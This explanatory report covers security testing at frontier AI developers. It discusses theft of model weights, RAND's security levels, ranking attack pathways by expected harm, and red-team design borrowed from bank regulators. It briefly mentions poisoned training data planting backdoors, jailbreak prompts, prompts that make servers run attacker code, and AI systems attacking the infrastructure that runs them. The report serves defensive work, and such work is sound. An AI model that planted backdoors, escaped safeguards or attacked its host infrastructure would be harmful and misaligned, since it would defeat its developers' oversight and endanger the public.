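# Testing frontier AI developers' security against their known highest-risk attack pathways

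## What attackers want from an AI developer, and how its security is tested

A frontier AI developer builds AI models at or near the limit of current capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Like any large technology company, a frontier developer has customer data, source code and money to protect. It also has assets that few other companies have, above all the trained models themselves. Criminals, competitors and foreign intelligence services all have reasons to want these assets. Security testing checks whether such attackers could succeed before they try. A developer can test for any weakness, or it can target routes it already knows to be dangerous, and a targeted test has to start from what the attacker wants.

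### What there is to steal or alter

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Developers train a model by adjusting these numbers, on thousands of specialised chips, until the model does its job well. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who copies the weights avoids the training and its cost. According to RAND, the thief then needs only computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit. RAND put the price of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and a thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

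Copying the weights also lets a thief use the model outside the developer's control. While a model runs on the developer's own servers, staff can watch for misuse, close accounts and repair faults. The only safeguard left in a stolen copy is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which further training can undo. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could remove the safeguards and then distribute the unrestricted model at scale.

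Once model weights are stolen, the developer cannot recall the copies. The best evidence comes from models whose developers deliberately publish the weights. Websites that host these models can take them down, which deters casual users, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) a determined person can still find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. Because a developer cannot disable stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password, nearly all the useful defence has to happen before the theft.

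It is harder to say how often this has happened. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. The two counts are compatible if leaks are not counted as thefts. The lack of documented thefts offers little reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of advanced state operations they knew of had never become public.

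The size of a frontier model's weights helps the defender, because moving terabytes of data takes time and leaves traces. Algorithmic insights lack this protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a rival who obtains these insights can save years. Some run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a short conversation, and they are found in documents, chat messages and researchers' heads as well as on servers.

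Stolen weights are useful immediately to anyone with the machines to run them. A stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but they can also use it on every model they train later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A spy who obtained the method before publication would have had no model to run, but could have used it to improve every language model they went on to train.

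An attacker may also want to sabotage a model. Anyone who can alter the model or its training data can damage the model or plant hidden behaviour in it. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) argued that this danger would grow as the leading countries drew level in AI, since a rival with nothing left to steal would still have a reason to sabotage. If sabotage left a model slightly less capable than it should have been after training, the developer could lose months before anyone suspected interference.

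Finally, attackers may want access to models that the developer has not released, or has released only to a few. The intruder uses the model without taking a copy. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began, according to the newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The developer can shut off such access once it notices, so the loss is smaller than if the weights were stolen, but the intruders keep whatever they produced in the meantime.

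### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Calling a developer "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. Most of the field now uses terms from RAND's 2024 report. Its five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5) rank attackers' operations by their people, time and money, and its five security levels (SL1 to SL5) rank a developer's protection by the attackers it can withstand. A developer at SL3 can probably stop operations up to OC3.

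| Level | The attacker's operation (OC) | Example of an attacker | Example of a measure at the matching security level (SL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker | Login with a second proof of identity besides the password |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
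| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less skill and money but real access | A well-known criminal hacking group | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| 4 | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's help | A foreign intelligence agency | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| 5 | A thousand experts, several years, up to $1 billion, with methods years ahead of public knowledge | One of the few operations that a leading state ranks highest | Weights on a fully isolated network, except for production use |

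The levels are cumulative, so SL4 includes everything in SL3. The third row combines disgruntled researchers and criminal gangs, which attack in different ways, because RAND found that defending against either costs about the same. RAND says systems at the lower levels can "likely" thwart their attackers, but for SL5 it says only that one could plausibly claim this. It adds that no developer could reach SL5 in 2024.

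The scale rests on expert judgement. RAND asked 32 specialists how feasible each method of attack was for each class of attacker, and the answers varied greatly between classes. RAND estimated that an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a developer's machine-learning software, while a top state might have more than an 80 per cent chance. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nobody has tested this by having OC4 attackers target a sample of SL4 companies, so a level is best read as an informed estimate of what would happen in an attack.

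The 2024 report dealt with theft of weights and left out sabotage, theft of insights and misuse of legitimate access, so a high level on its scale gives no assurance about those threats.

In 2026 RAND filled in several of the gaps. On 20 July Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a parallel set of five levels for algorithmic insights, measured against the same five classes of attacker. A developer that thinks its weights are the likelier target can now aim, for example, for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published on 4 August, sets out a design for SL5 buildings that run trained models, and covers tampering as well as theft. Three weeks later, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) listed 262 controls, adapted from a United States government catalogue and meant to be adopted within six to 12 months.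 This may matter most to testers, because an auditor can check the controls one at a time, whereas RAND had insisted that its 2024 benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance scheme. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), is work on SL5 from outside RAND. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just under it.

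### Six kinds of security test

RAND's security levels include testing requirements. SL1 requires only internal reviews. SL2 adds external reviews, and SL3 adds continuous penetration testing and a well-funded external red team that can read the designs and the code. At SL4, the testers try to extract the model weights. People use the names of these tests loosely, and some vendors sell one kind of test under the name of another, so it helps to ask what a company would learn from each.

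A company runs a vulnerability scan to learn which of its machines have known flaws. A program checks the software on each machine in the network against a published list of flaws. Scans can run every night, but they cover only flaws already catalogued, on machines the scanner can reach. According to RAND, the breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw for which a patch had been available for more than two years. The flaw was in a media program on an employee's own computer, so a scan of the company's network would probably have missed it.

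A penetration test shows only whether skilled people can break into an agreed set of systems within an agreed number of weeks. The testers exploit the weaknesses they find and combine them, which a scanner rarely does.

A security audit checks whether the controls a company claims to have exist and work. The auditor compares documents, settings and access records with a standard. An audit can establish, for example, that two people approved every access to the weights last quarter, but it cannot reveal a danger that the standard's drafters never thought of.

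A red-team exercise is the closest of the six to a real attack. It tests whether a particular kind of attacker could reach a particular goal, and whether the company's staff would notice in time. The red team chooses its route, hides its activity and may use deception or physical entry if the rules allow. The staff who detect and respond to attacks usually do not know about the test, but a small control group does and can stop it. The exercise is called a threat-led test when its scenario is based on intelligence about the attackers the company actually faces.

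In a tabletop exercise, managers, engineers and lawyers talk through an invented incident, without a real attack, to find out who would make each decision and whether they would have the information they need. They can rehearse steps that a red team could not safely provoke, such as taking the company's main product offline. In a bug bounty, the company pays members of the public for each flaw they report, and learns what a large number of people can find from outside. Because these people have no insider's account and are paid per flaw, they have little reason to spend months on a long attack path to the model weights, and they normally don't have permission to try.

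### The other meaning of red-teaming

In AI, "red-teaming" also has a separate meaning, and the same companies do both kinds. AI red-teaming tests a model's answers. Testers write prompts meant to get past the model's safeguards, a practice known as jailbreaking, and see whether it will produce, for example, instructions for building a weapon. Much of this testing is now automated. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one model writes the hostile prompts, the target model replies, and a third model judges the replies.

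All of this testing typically uses the same access that customers have. A model could pass every such test while its weights were stored unprotected, and its refusals would offer little protection once someone had stolen the weights. When a developer announces that it has red-teamed a new model, readers should check whether it tested the model's behavior or the company's own security.

AI red teams and the older cybersecurity red teams have had little to do with each other. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cybersecurity red-teaming. None of the cybersecurity papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning a system, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting ordinary software. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly criticises AI red teams for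 concentrating on the model and neglecting the systems around it. Sinha and colleagues want to merge the two fields, arguing that attackers exploit the weakest point, whichever field it belongs to. Opponents argue that AI is fundamentally different from other software and that cybersecurity's habits would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast.

For a developer's security, the case for merging AI red-teaming with security testing is strong on at least one point, because a prompt can be a step in stealing a model's weights. RAND's list of ways to get at weights includes prompts that make the system running a model execute an attacker's code. A tester who tries this writes prompts, as an AI red-teamer does, but succeeds only by getting further into the company's servers. Whether the exercise counts as AI red-teaming or security testing depends on its goal.

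### Known highest-risk pathways

An attack pathway is a sequence of steps that takes an attacker from a starting point, such as a stolen password, to a harmful goal, such as copying the weights. RAND listed 38 individual attack techniques in 2024, and a real campaign will usually combine several. The risk of a pathway is roughly its expected harm: the chance that somebody tries it, times the chance that every step succeeds, times the damage at the end. Suppose a pathway has three steps, and an attacker who reaches each one gets past it half the time. One attempt in eight then succeeds. If a new control cuts the chance of passing the last step to one in twenty, only one attempt in eighty succeeds, provided the control works as intended, which testers can check.

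A known highest-risk pathway is one that the developer has identified and that carries a large share of the total expected harm. The developer may know of it from its own analysis, an earlier test or an incident at another company. The theft of model weights cannot be undone, so a pathway to them can belong in this group even if its chance of success is modest, ahead of many easier pathways to things that can be replaced.

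A hypothetical case shows how such a pathway can stay open at a company that tests regularly. A developer keeps the weights of its newest model in a cluster where two people must approve any access and a limit on outgoing data would slow a thief down. Some months ago, an engineering team copied the weights to a second cloud provider to compare running costs, and gave a contractor's account permission to read them. That copy has neither protection. The security team has found it and recorded it in its risk register, with a note to delete it when the comparison ends, but the comparison has not ended.

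The company's yearly penetration test covers the public website, the customer interface and the office network, and the contract allows three weeks. The testers are competent and report fourteen flaws, none of them serious. The company fixes them all within a month, and its customers receive a clean and accurate summary. But the test did not cover the second provider, where anyone who tricks the contractor out of a password can log in and download the model. RAND warned in 2024 that if a less secure copy exists, a thief can take the weights however thorough the rest of the security is. A test of this pathway would have given the red team the contractor's account at the start, which testers call an assumed breach, and measured how much data the team could download before anyone cut it off.

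## Choosing which pathways to test

A frontier developer knows of far more ways to attack it than its testers can try. A serious red-team exercise takes weeks or months of skilled work, so even a rich company can run only a few each year and has to choose which pathways to test. Developers usually start with published lists of attacks, but these are long, and any rankings they include are meant for a typical company.

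### Published lists of attacks

The best-known list is RAND's from 2024, which sorts 38 attack vectors into nine categories. RAND collected candidates from the literature and expert interviews, then looked for evidence that someone had used each one successfully against a real system. It kept a vector without such evidence if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, as it did for several AI-specific attacks. It also kept a few techniques used by states because several experts attested to real, unpublicized cases.

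The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the highest-priority operations of leading states). A score of 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent. The table shows one vector from each category, with RAND's published scores.

| Category | Vectors in it | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
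|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that the company has not updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Flaws in that system's own code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
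| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Prompts that make a server run the attacker's code | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planting a malicious portable device | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with code the company builds on | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

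For these scores, RAND asked experts to consider a single operation by the most capable attackers in the class against an average technology company with only SL1 protection, the lowest of the five security levels. Success meant getting closer to the weights, possibly with several steps remaining. Each estimate also covers whether the weakness exists in the target and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk of using it. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the scores are rough central estimates, not calculated averages.

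The experts agreed fairly closely about ordinary digital attacks but disagreed widely about physical entry, supply chains, human intelligence and side channels (such as reading secrets from a machine's stray radio signals). Most were very unsure about the AI-specific attacks. The scores are therefore more reliable for the attacks that conventional penetration testers already know well than for those where a developer has most to learn from a test.

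How much the scores narrow the list depends on the attacker. For OC3, the class of criminal gangs and insiders, 13 of the 38 vectors score 4 or 5 and nine score 1, so the scores help a developer choose which to test. For OC5, the class of leading states, 20 of the 38 score 5, and a developer worried about such an attacker would have to choose among those 20 on other grounds.

RAND's 2026 control set for SL3 provides a first shortlist, since its 262 controls target 31 high-feasibility vectors. That is close to the 29 vectors that score above 1 for OC3 in the 2024 table, where RAND treated any score above 1 as feasible. That threshold is sensible for deciding what to defend against, because one missing control may be enough to let an attacker in. But a red team cannot run 31 realistic exercises in a year, and testing each vector alone would miss the combinations that real attackers use.

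For algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the nine categories and arrived at 44 vectors. Six are new:

- surveillance from outside the building
- surveillance from inside it
- reading a screen over somebody's shoulder
- drawing a researcher out in conversation
- former employees who take knowledge with them
- poisoned training data that makes the finished model leak what it knows

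Brass-Gershovich and colleagues checked each candidate vector against five criteria. One criterion, also useful to testers, was that a vector had to call for different security measures from the others. If the same control stops two attacks, one test may be enough for both. Their experts worried most about human intelligence operations. They also judged that even amateurs could carry out some attacks, such as using exposed passwords or exploiting badly configured systems, because these attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

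### From a harm to a set of pathways

To turn such a list into a plan, the security team first names the harm it wants to prevent, precisely enough that everyone would agree on whether it had happened. One example is "an outsider copies the full weights of our newest model." "A serious breach" is too vague for the team to work back to the steps an attacker would need.

Which attacks belong on the list depends on which harms the developer wants to prevent. RAND left the poisoning of training data off its list because its subject was theft. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) starts from tampering instead. It separates sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker, and ranks poisoned training data as the main route to both. It cites research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that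 a trigger sets off) in models of very different sizes. An attacker can put such documents on the public internet and wait for the developer to collect them.

Next, the team draws the pathways, working backwards from the attacker's goal. To take the weights, an attacker has to move them out of the network. Before that, the attacker needs an account or program that can read them, and before that, some way to get hold of the account or plant the program. At each point the team asks what else would work, and goes through RAND's nine categories for ideas. The engineers who run the systems should take part, because they know about things like a forgotten test server or a copy somebody made to compare cloud prices. Sinha and colleagues recommend that red teams also estimate, before an exercise begins, what each asset is worth and how likely attackers are to exploit it.

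### Estimating the steps

The team can use RAND's score as a first guess for each step, then adjust it for the developer's defences, which ought to be better than SL1. Multiplying the chances together can give a badly wrong result.

The most common mistake is to treat the steps as independent. Suppose half of all attackers are amateurs who get past any given step one time in ten, and half are experts who get past it nine times in ten. On average, attackers pass a given step half the time, so treating three steps as independent gives a success rate of 12.5 per cent. The real rate is about 36.5 per cent, because the experts get through all three steps 73 per cent of the time and the amateurs almost never do. The team can avoid this error by assessing each class of attacker separately, and by estimating the chance of passing each step for attackers who have passed the earlier ones.

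RAND's bands are also wide. If a pathway has three steps and each scores 3, meaning a 40 to 60 per cent chance of success, the whole pathway could succeed anywhere from 6 to 22 per cent of the time. If two pathways differ by less than that, the scores alone cannot rank them. Each score also describes a single operation, and repeated attempts raise the chance of success. An attacker with a 6 per cent chance per attempt has a 46 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

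The chance that anyone will try is even harder to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed thefts, so estimates can't be based on past cases. Some analysts rely on the price of an attack instead, reasoning that few people will spend $500,000 on an unknown flaw in a web browser. RAND warns that this reasoning is misleading for states, which stockpile and reuse such tools, so one more attack costs them much less than the full price.

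The 2024 scores are also becoming outdated. RAND marked seven vectors as likely to change very quickly: social engineering, password cracking and the five AI-specific attacks. It did not mark the discovery of unknown software flaws, at which it gave amateurs less than a 20 per cent chance of succeeding. *AI Security Priorities* now lists finding vulnerabilities as something AI helps attackers do, so this score is one of the first a developer should revise.

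### A worked example

A hypothetical developer has mapped three attack pathways. In the stolen-login pathway, an outsider tricks an engineer into revealing a password, uses the engineer's account to reach the servers that hold the model weights, and copies the weights out. In the tampered-package pathway, an attacker hides malicious code in free software that the developer uses, reaches the same servers through it, and copies the weights out in the same way. In the bribed-insider pathway, an employee takes a bribe to alter training data and gets the change past a reviewer, and the resulting backdoor survives the checks on the finished model. The developer scores the harm from losing the weights at 100 and the harm from releasing a model with a backdoor at 200.

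| Pathway | Chance of an attempt this year | Chance at each step | Chance that all steps succeed | Harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen login | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.06 | 100 | 3.0 |
| Bribed insider | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.10 | 200 | 2.0 |
| Tampered package | 0.4 | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.03 | 100 | 1.2 |

For the stolen login, the expected harm is 0.5 × 0.06 × 100 = 3.0, the highest of the three.

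A test prevents harm only if it leads to a repair, so its value depends on how much expected harm the repair would remove. Suppose every test exposes one weakness, and repairing it halves the attacker's chance of success at that step. Repairing the password step would remove half of 3.0, or 1.5. Both theft pathways end with copying the weights out, so a repair there would remove half of 3.0 and half of 1.2, or 2.1 in total. Sending fake emails to engineers is therefore not necessarily the best first test.

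| Step tested | Expected harm removed | The same, if bribery attempts are twice as likely |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights out | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Stealing an engineer's login | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Getting altered training data past review | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Planting code in a software package | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The test of the shared copying step is worth most, although looking at any single pathway in the first table would not have shown this. Its rank also depends less on the guesses. If the chance of a bribery attempt is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the bribed insider becomes the worst pathway, with an expected harm of 4.0, and the test of the review step overtakes the login test. The copying test still ranks first, by a small margin. Doubling the chance of a package attack instead moves that pathway from third place to second and raises the worth of the copying test to 2.7. When the estimates are this rough,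 a test that stays near the top as they change is a better choice than one that ranks first under only one set of estimates.

Finding shared steps by hand gets harder as the number of pathways grows, but there are precedents for doing it systematically. *A Methodology for Quantifying the Value of Cybersecurity Investments in the Navy* (Wilson, Arena and colleagues, 2022) scores possible spending on 12 scales, grouped into impact and exploitability. *Threat Based Risk Profiling Methodology*, from FedRAMP, the US government programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, scores the controls in SP 800-53, a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, for how much each does to stop, detect or respond to known threats. RAND's SL3 controls come from the same catalogue, so a developer could mark each one on its own pathways. A control that several dangerous pathways depend on is a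 good candidate for a test.

The team then lowers the value of any test that recent testing already covers. Suppose a red team attacked the copying step last quarter, and the developer fixed what it found and confirmed the fix with a retest. If there is now only a one in four chance of finding another weakness as serious, the value of a new copying test falls from 2.1 to about 0.5. The login test then ranks first at 1.5, unless the higher estimate for bribery is right, in which case the review test ranks first at 2.0. Because the choice depends on that uncertain estimate, the team should spend a few days questioning people who know how spies recruit insiders before it commits months to either test.

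An old test should count only for the attacker it imitated and for the system as it was then. Holding out against a team using a criminal gang's methods is little evidence that the system would hold out against a state's, and a new cloud provider can make last year's result irrelevant. The effort each test takes also matters. If the review test takes twice as many weeks as the login test, its 2.0 should be halved to 1.0, which puts the login test ahead again.

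Some tests are poor value because their results are already known. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that its security could not counter sophisticated insiders or advanced state hackers. Paying a red team to confirm this would be a waste, but testing how long such an attacker could go unnoticed, or which defence delays the attacker most, could change what the company builds next.

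### The argument over focused testing

The main argument for concentrating tests on a few pathways is that good testers are scarce. According to *AI Security Priorities*, a developer can generally hire a red team that can imitate OC3 attackers and some at OC4, often at high cost, but no commercial service can fully imitate an OC5 operation. Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI developers, and they disclose that the agenda's recommendations could bring Irregular business. The claim is still easy to believe, because no security firm could put an OC5 operation's thousand experts on one client.

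Harm is also spread very unevenly across pathways. In the worked example, 4.2 of the 6.2 units of expected harm depend on the attacker being able to copy the weights out. A developer that divided its effort equally among RAND's 31 vectors would give each about 3 per cent, regardless of how much harm it could do. Sinha and colleagues list the use of threat models to find the highest-risk weaknesses as a strength of traditional cybersecurity red teams.

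But if attackers look for the weakest point, as the same paper argues, closing one route will send some of them to another. Suppose the invented developer closes the stolen-login pathway completely. On paper, this removes 3.0 units of expected harm. But if everyone who would have tried the login turns to the software package instead, the chance of a package attack could rise from 0.4 to as much as 0.9. The package's expected harm would then rise from 1.2 to 2.7, cancelling half of the gain. This is a stronger reason to concentrate on steps that pathways share than to avoid concentrating at all, because an attacker who switches from the login to the package still has to copy the weights out. A developer should also recalculate the whole table after each major repair.

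Unknown pathways are a more serious problem, because a developer cannot rank what it has not thought of. RAND assumes that some attack vectors are still unknown to all security experts, particularly those used by state attackers, and notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. AI developers also face threats that are still taking shape, such as attacks by AI systems on the infrastructure that runs them. *AI Security Priorities* ranks modelling these attacks fifth among the most cost-effective projects in the field. A developer that waits for a standard list of such attacks may start testing for them too late.

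A list of known attacks is a biased sample of the attacks that exist. RAND listed an attack only if it had public evidence, support from most of the experts who commented, or several witnesses, so an attack that only one intelligence agency has mastered would probably be missing. RAND also acknowledges that a detailed framework like its own can draw attention away from an organisation's own needs towards a fixed set of requirements. A team that has spent a year testing 31 vectors may come to assume that there are no others to worry about.

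The usual answer is to reserve part of the testing budget for open-ended work, in which the red team receives a goal, such as obtaining the newest model's weights, and chooses its own attack path. *AI Security Priorities* similarly calls for mechanisms to ensure that attack strategies vary between exercises.

Tests of AI models' answers offer some indirect support for this. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) had an AI system make 22,500 attempts to get harmful answers out of five models, changing only the instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named either a broad type of harm or one very specific harm than when they fell in between. Writing prompts is very different from breaking into a data centre, and the study measured how often attacks worked, not how many new kinds the attacker found. If the pattern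 carries over, a developer would do better to combine tightly specified tests with very open ones than to give every red team a vague theme such as "cloud security".

Time spent on open-ended testing leaves less for targeted tests. Suppose a developer has 100 weeks of testers' time a year and each targeted test takes five. It can run 20 tests, or 16 if it reserves a fifth of the time for open-ended work. It should drop the four lowest-ranked tests, which loses less than a fifth of the benefit if the ranking is roughly right. It is harder to accept that much of the reserved time will produce nothing. If the testers find no new route in a month, the security team cannot tell whether the defences are good or the testers were unlucky. The team also has no particular step to record as tested, so a manager looking for savings will be tempted to cut this work first.

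Testing effort reserved for pathways not on the developer's list is easy to waste. Testers who can choose their own route tend to repeat what has worked before, usually exploiting stolen passwords and outdated software. The developer can prevent this by excluding the pathways already on its list and choosing testers who did not help write it.

Nobody has shown what share to reserve for open-ended teams. A developer can start with perhaps a fifth and adjust it based on the results. If these teams keep reaching their goal by routes that were not on the list, the list is poor and the developer should increase the reserve.

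A cheaper way to check for missing pathways, which does not involve attacking anything, is to ask a second group to draw the pathways without seeing the first group's work. Suppose the first group finds 20 and the second finds 15, of which 10 are the same. The first group has caught two-thirds of what the second found. If it caught two-thirds of everything, there are about 30 pathways in total, and the two groups together have found 25. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The true number of pathways is probably higher, because people with the same training tend to think of the same attacks and overlook the same ones. The second group should therefore include some people who do not work in security, such as the engineers who run the training jobs.

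## Setting up the exercise: who attacks, from where and under what rules

Once a developer has chosen a pathway to test, it has to design an attack that is realistic enough to be informative and safe enough to run on systems it depends on. Financial regulators have supervised attacks of this kind on banks for more than ten years, and they publish their procedures. An AI developer can borrow most of the design but has to change some of it, partly because it cannot recover stolen weights the way a bank can restore a damaged system from a backup.

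### How banks run threat-led tests

British regulators have used a scheme called CBEST since 2014. The European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Authorities can choose whether to adopt TIBER-EU, but the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has made threat-led tests a legal duty for selected financial firms since January 2025. Articles 26 and 27 of DORA require a test at least every three years, as Regulation Tomorrow (2025), a blog on financial regulation, explains. The ECB (2025) oversees the tests at the largest banks and may change that interval. It notes in its guide for those banks that DORA's rules take precedence over TIBER-EU.

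Both schemes divide the work in much the same way. A control group inside the bank plans the test and manages its risks. An outside intelligence firm studies who might attack the bank and what they could find out about it. The red team uses that research to attack live systems, and the defenders learn of the test only after the attack is over. An official from the supervising authority follows the whole exercise. In TIBER-EU this official, called the test manager, approves the attack plan and can refuse to recognise the test if, for example, someone reveals that it is taking place. Neither scheme gives the bank a pass or fail result.

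The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a guide for participating firms, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) give these timetables:

| | CBEST | TIBER-EU |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | About 6 weeks | Up to 6 months |
| Intelligence and choice of scenarios | About 10 weeks | About 4 to 6 weeks |
| Planning and attack | About 14 weeks, including a review of the results | About 2 to 3 weeks to plan, then at least 12 weeks of attack |
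| Closure | About 4 weeks | Up to 18 weeks, plus the authority's time to assess the reports |
| Frequency | When the regulator asks, sometimes after an incident, or when a firm volunteers | Normally every three years |
| Red team | Accredited outside firm | Outside firm strongly preferred |

The CBEST phases add up to about eight months, but the Bank of England finds that exercises take nine to 12 months on average. A TIBER-EU test can take about 15 months even if the attack lasts only the minimum 12 weeks. Part of this time is spent hiring outside firms, so an AI developer that keeps a testing firm under contract and has already mapped its attack pathways can start much sooner.

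### The goal and the attacker

In TIBER-EU, the control group sets at least one "flag" for each system in scope, meaning something the red team must achieve there, such as altering a record. A test needs at least three scenarios, which together must threaten the secrecy of data, its accuracy and the availability of a service. The first two threats apply to an AI developer almost unchanged, as theft of model weights and tampering with a model. Availability matters less, since an outage is obvious and engineers can repair it. The developer might replace that scenario with one in which the red team tries to gain unauthorized use of an unreleased model.

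A flag at the end of a pathway, such as moving the newest model's weights to a server outside the company, tests every defence on the way and shows whether they work together. A flag at a single step, such as reading the weights from an engineer's account, takes less time and gives a clearer answer about that step. The single step is better when the developer has just changed one control, but the red team should attempt the whole pathway when nobody knows where an attacker would get stuck.

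Bank testers use the intelligence firm's research to choose which attacker to imitate. AI developers have less evidence, because there is no confirmed theft of model weights to study. TIBER-EU allows only one of its three scenarios to depart from the firm's intelligence, for instance to try methods that nobody has seen in use yet. An AI developer should drop that limit, or it may never test the AI-specific attacks that RAND listed based only on expert opinion.

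A red team imitating a particular attacker also has to avoid techniques that attacker lacks. If a team playing a criminal gang gets in with a technique that only a state has, the developer learns little about whether a gang could do the same. This restriction means that good testers will find weaknesses they can't use in the exercise. They can record them for the developer to test later against a stronger simulated attacker.

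### Starting outside or already inside

A red team that starts outside the developer's network must first get in, by deceiving an employee or breaking into an internet-facing server. Only an exercise that starts this way shows how hard it is to get in, but this first step can take up all the time available. If the team had a one in three chance of getting an engineer's login in the time allowed, two in three exercises would end without testing the defences around the weights.

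An assumed breach avoids this by starting the red team inside the network. The Bank of England sees value in simulating insiders and compromised suppliers for a similar reason. These simulations test the controls inside a network, where defences may be weaker than at its edge.

The result of an assumed breach depends heavily on which account the developer gives the red team. If 400 of its 2,000 employees have the same rights, the starting point is plausible, because an attacker would need to fool only one of the 400. If only three people have those rights, the test has skipped the hard step of compromising one of them, and a success will look more alarming than it is.

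Both financial schemes allow a mixture. The red team starts outside, and if it gets stuck, the control group gives it a "leg-up", such as a working login, so that it can attack the next stage. The ECB wants the control group to prepare leg-ups in advance, because creating an unusual account mid-attack could alert the defenders. A leg-up should not hand over the flag or switch off a security control, and the report must list every leg-up. In a 12-week test of a stolen-login pathway, a developer might give the red team four weeks to steal a login before supplying one, which leaves at least eight weeks to attack the servers that hold the weights.

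Banerjee and Aarne propose the opposite order for attacks on the training process. Their red team starts with every advantage, including full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time, and loses some of these in each later round. The developer learns how much help an attacker needs to get past the defenders. This takes several rounds, so it suits short tests better than year-long exercises.

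### What the testers know, and who knows about them

The ECB reports that the more a bank tells its testers, the more it gains from the test. It says the information should be limited to what an advanced attacker could have found with more time than the testers have and without their legal or moral constraints. An AI developer worried about states can share a lot within that limit. A foreign intelligence agency can recruit an employee and read internal documents for years, so the developer can fairly give testers imitating one its network diagrams and the names of the engineers who handle the weights.

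Testers who start from a diagram tend to attack what is on it. The diagram will not show a copy of the weights made after it was drawn, so it can lead the testers away from the easiest target. The control group can reduce this problem by withholding the documents for the first week or two, while the red team makes its own survey.

Defenders who expect an attack watch more closely than usual, so a secret test gives a better measure of whether they would notice a real one. The Bank of England postpones its assessment of a firm's threat-intelligence staff until after the attack, because the questions might reveal that a test was under way. It limits the control group to people essential to the test, usually with one expert for each system. All documents refer to the firm by a code name.

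An announced test is cheaper, safer and quicker than a secret one. The red team and the defenders can try an attack together, see whether an alarm goes off, adjust it and try again the same afternoon. A developer that has never tested a pathway should probably begin this way, because an announced test can find basic faults, such as an alarm that was never connected, without a year of secrecy. A secret exercise becomes worthwhile once the developer believes its alarms work.

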